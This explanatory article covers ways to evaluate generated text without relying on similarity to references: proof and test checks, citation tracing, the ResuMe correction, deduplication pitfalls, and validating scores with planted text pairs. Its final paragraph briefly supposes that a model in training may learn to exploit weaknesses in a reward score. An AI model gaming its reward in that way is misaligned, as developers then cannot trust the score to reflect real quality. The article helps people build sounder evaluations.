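For some text, a program or a reader can check the part that matters without judging the overall quality. A proof checker such as Lean does this for formal proofs. Software tests do it for code by running a program and comparing what it does with what it should do. In both cases, a correct answer passes even if it looks strange.

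Direct checks also allow human and machine work to be compared without treating the human work as the standard. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares the accuracy of 12 junior accountants and AI models on simplified accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. The accountants' answers would have been poor references because most of their content was wrong. The study covers only four well-defined tasks, and its publisher, Mercor, sells expert data and evaluations to AI developers.

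Cited sources allow a similar check on factual writing. DEER's method splits a report into claims and tests whether the sources support them. Many claims have no citation of their own, so a language model first traces each of these back to the earlier sentences it depends on. In one of the paper's examples, a cited sentence says that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency. The next sentence attributes this to the cell's layered materials, so the same citation applies to it. No earlier citation applies to a later claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane.

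A developer can combine such checks with a checklist so that a high score on one can't offset a failure on the other. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark, a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication. This is stricter than averaging the two scores, which would let thoroughness make up for a false citation.

Direct checks fail when they leave out something important. A program can pass every test and still break in a situation the tests don't cover. A claim can match a source that is wrong. An essay made entirely of supported claims may still be dull or badly argued.

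### Corrections that keep the reference

A developer who already has references may prefer to correct the similarity score. Noh, Oh and Jung (2024), in *Beyond Reference*, proposed a correction for translation called ResuMe. It estimates how much better or worse the candidate is than its reference and adds the result to an ordinary metric. If *s* is the metric's score and δ the estimated difference in quality, the corrected score is

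$$S(x,r)=s(x,r)+\delta(x,r)$$

A positive δ means the candidate is better than the reference, so *S* can be higher than it would be for a copy of the reference. They report the correction improved agreement with human judgements of both single segments and whole systems.

In the earlier example with four candidates, the copy scored 1.00, the weak paraphrase 0.93 and the better text 0.78. If δ is 0 for the copy, −0.20 for the paraphrase and 0.30 for the better text, the corrected scores are 1.00, 0.73 and 1.08, which ranks them correctly. If δ for the better text is only 0.20, its corrected score is 0.98 and the copy ranks first again. The correction therefore depends on a model that can identify better writing, and a developer who has such a model might do as well using it alone.

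Other corrections also add information about quality. Zaikis and colleagues added surface features and trained on reviewers' decisions, and PrefBERT learned from ratings which differences from a reference matter. Using several references makes a score less dependent on one writer's choices, as the results for three and ten expert reports suggest, but it adds no information about quality.

### Where similarity is the right measure

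Similarity needs no correction when the developer wants to know how alike two texts are. Embeddings are very good at finding copies and close paraphrases, so they are useful for detecting unattributed reuse and removing duplicates from training data. For exact copying, a plain text search is simpler and gives clearer evidence. Wang and colleagues used this kind of search to check that their checklists didn't reproduce the source reports. They took 3,881 strings of 20 characters from a sample of the checklists and found none in the reports.

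Removing duplicates needs care because a text and its contradiction can look like duplicates. With the encoder in Frias's example, a cut-off of 0.95 would mark "Withhold the study drug…" and "Administer the study drug…" as duplicates, and a program that deleted one could delete the correct one. Similarity works better for choosing pairs for a reader or a more precise check to compare.

Embedding similarity is also good for detecting text on the wrong subject. An answer about football in a collection of tax advice will usually have a low cosine similarity with every reference. The cut-off for this check should be low enough to keep unusual texts on the right subject, and the developer should read a sample of the rejected texts.

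### Testing a score with planted texts

Before trusting any of these scores, a developer can plant texts of known quality among the candidates and check whether the score ranks them correctly. Informed readers should grade the planted texts first, without seeing the scores. The test needs four kinds of pairs.

| Text that should score higher | Text that should score lower | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
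| Excellent, unlike the references | Poor, like the references | Whether resemblance outweighs quality |
| Excellent, unlike the references | Copy of a mediocre reference | Whether a text can beat its references |
| Faithful paraphrase of a good text | The same text with its main claims reversed | Whether the score registers meaning |
| Ordinary but sound | Off-topic | Whether the score can work as a basic filter |

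The excellent texts should be work the developer would want to keep, such as a clear table where every reference uses prose, or a sound argument for an unpopular conclusion. The poor ones can have a reference's opening and vocabulary but faulty reasoning. The paraphrase and the reversed version should each share about the same number of words with the original, or the test will measure wording instead of meaning. The copied references should be the only planted texts in the reference set.

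The result is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order, counting ties as half. The developer should calculate it separately for each kind of pair, because easy pairs can hide failures on the others. Suppose 170 of 200 pairs include an off-topic text, and the score orders all of these correctly but only 3 of the remaining 30. The overall result is 86.5%, but the result for those 30 pairs, which matter most, is 10%.

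With 100 separate pairs of one kind, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Some results can be predicted without an experiment. For example, cosine similarity under the maximum rule will get every pair with a copied reference wrong.

A score that passes only the off-topic test can be used to discard irrelevant text, but it shouldn't be used to choose the best article or to reward a model in training. A score that passes all four tests still needs retesting if it is used as a reward. The retest should use texts from the model in training, because that model may learn to exploit a weakness that none of the planted texts exposed.
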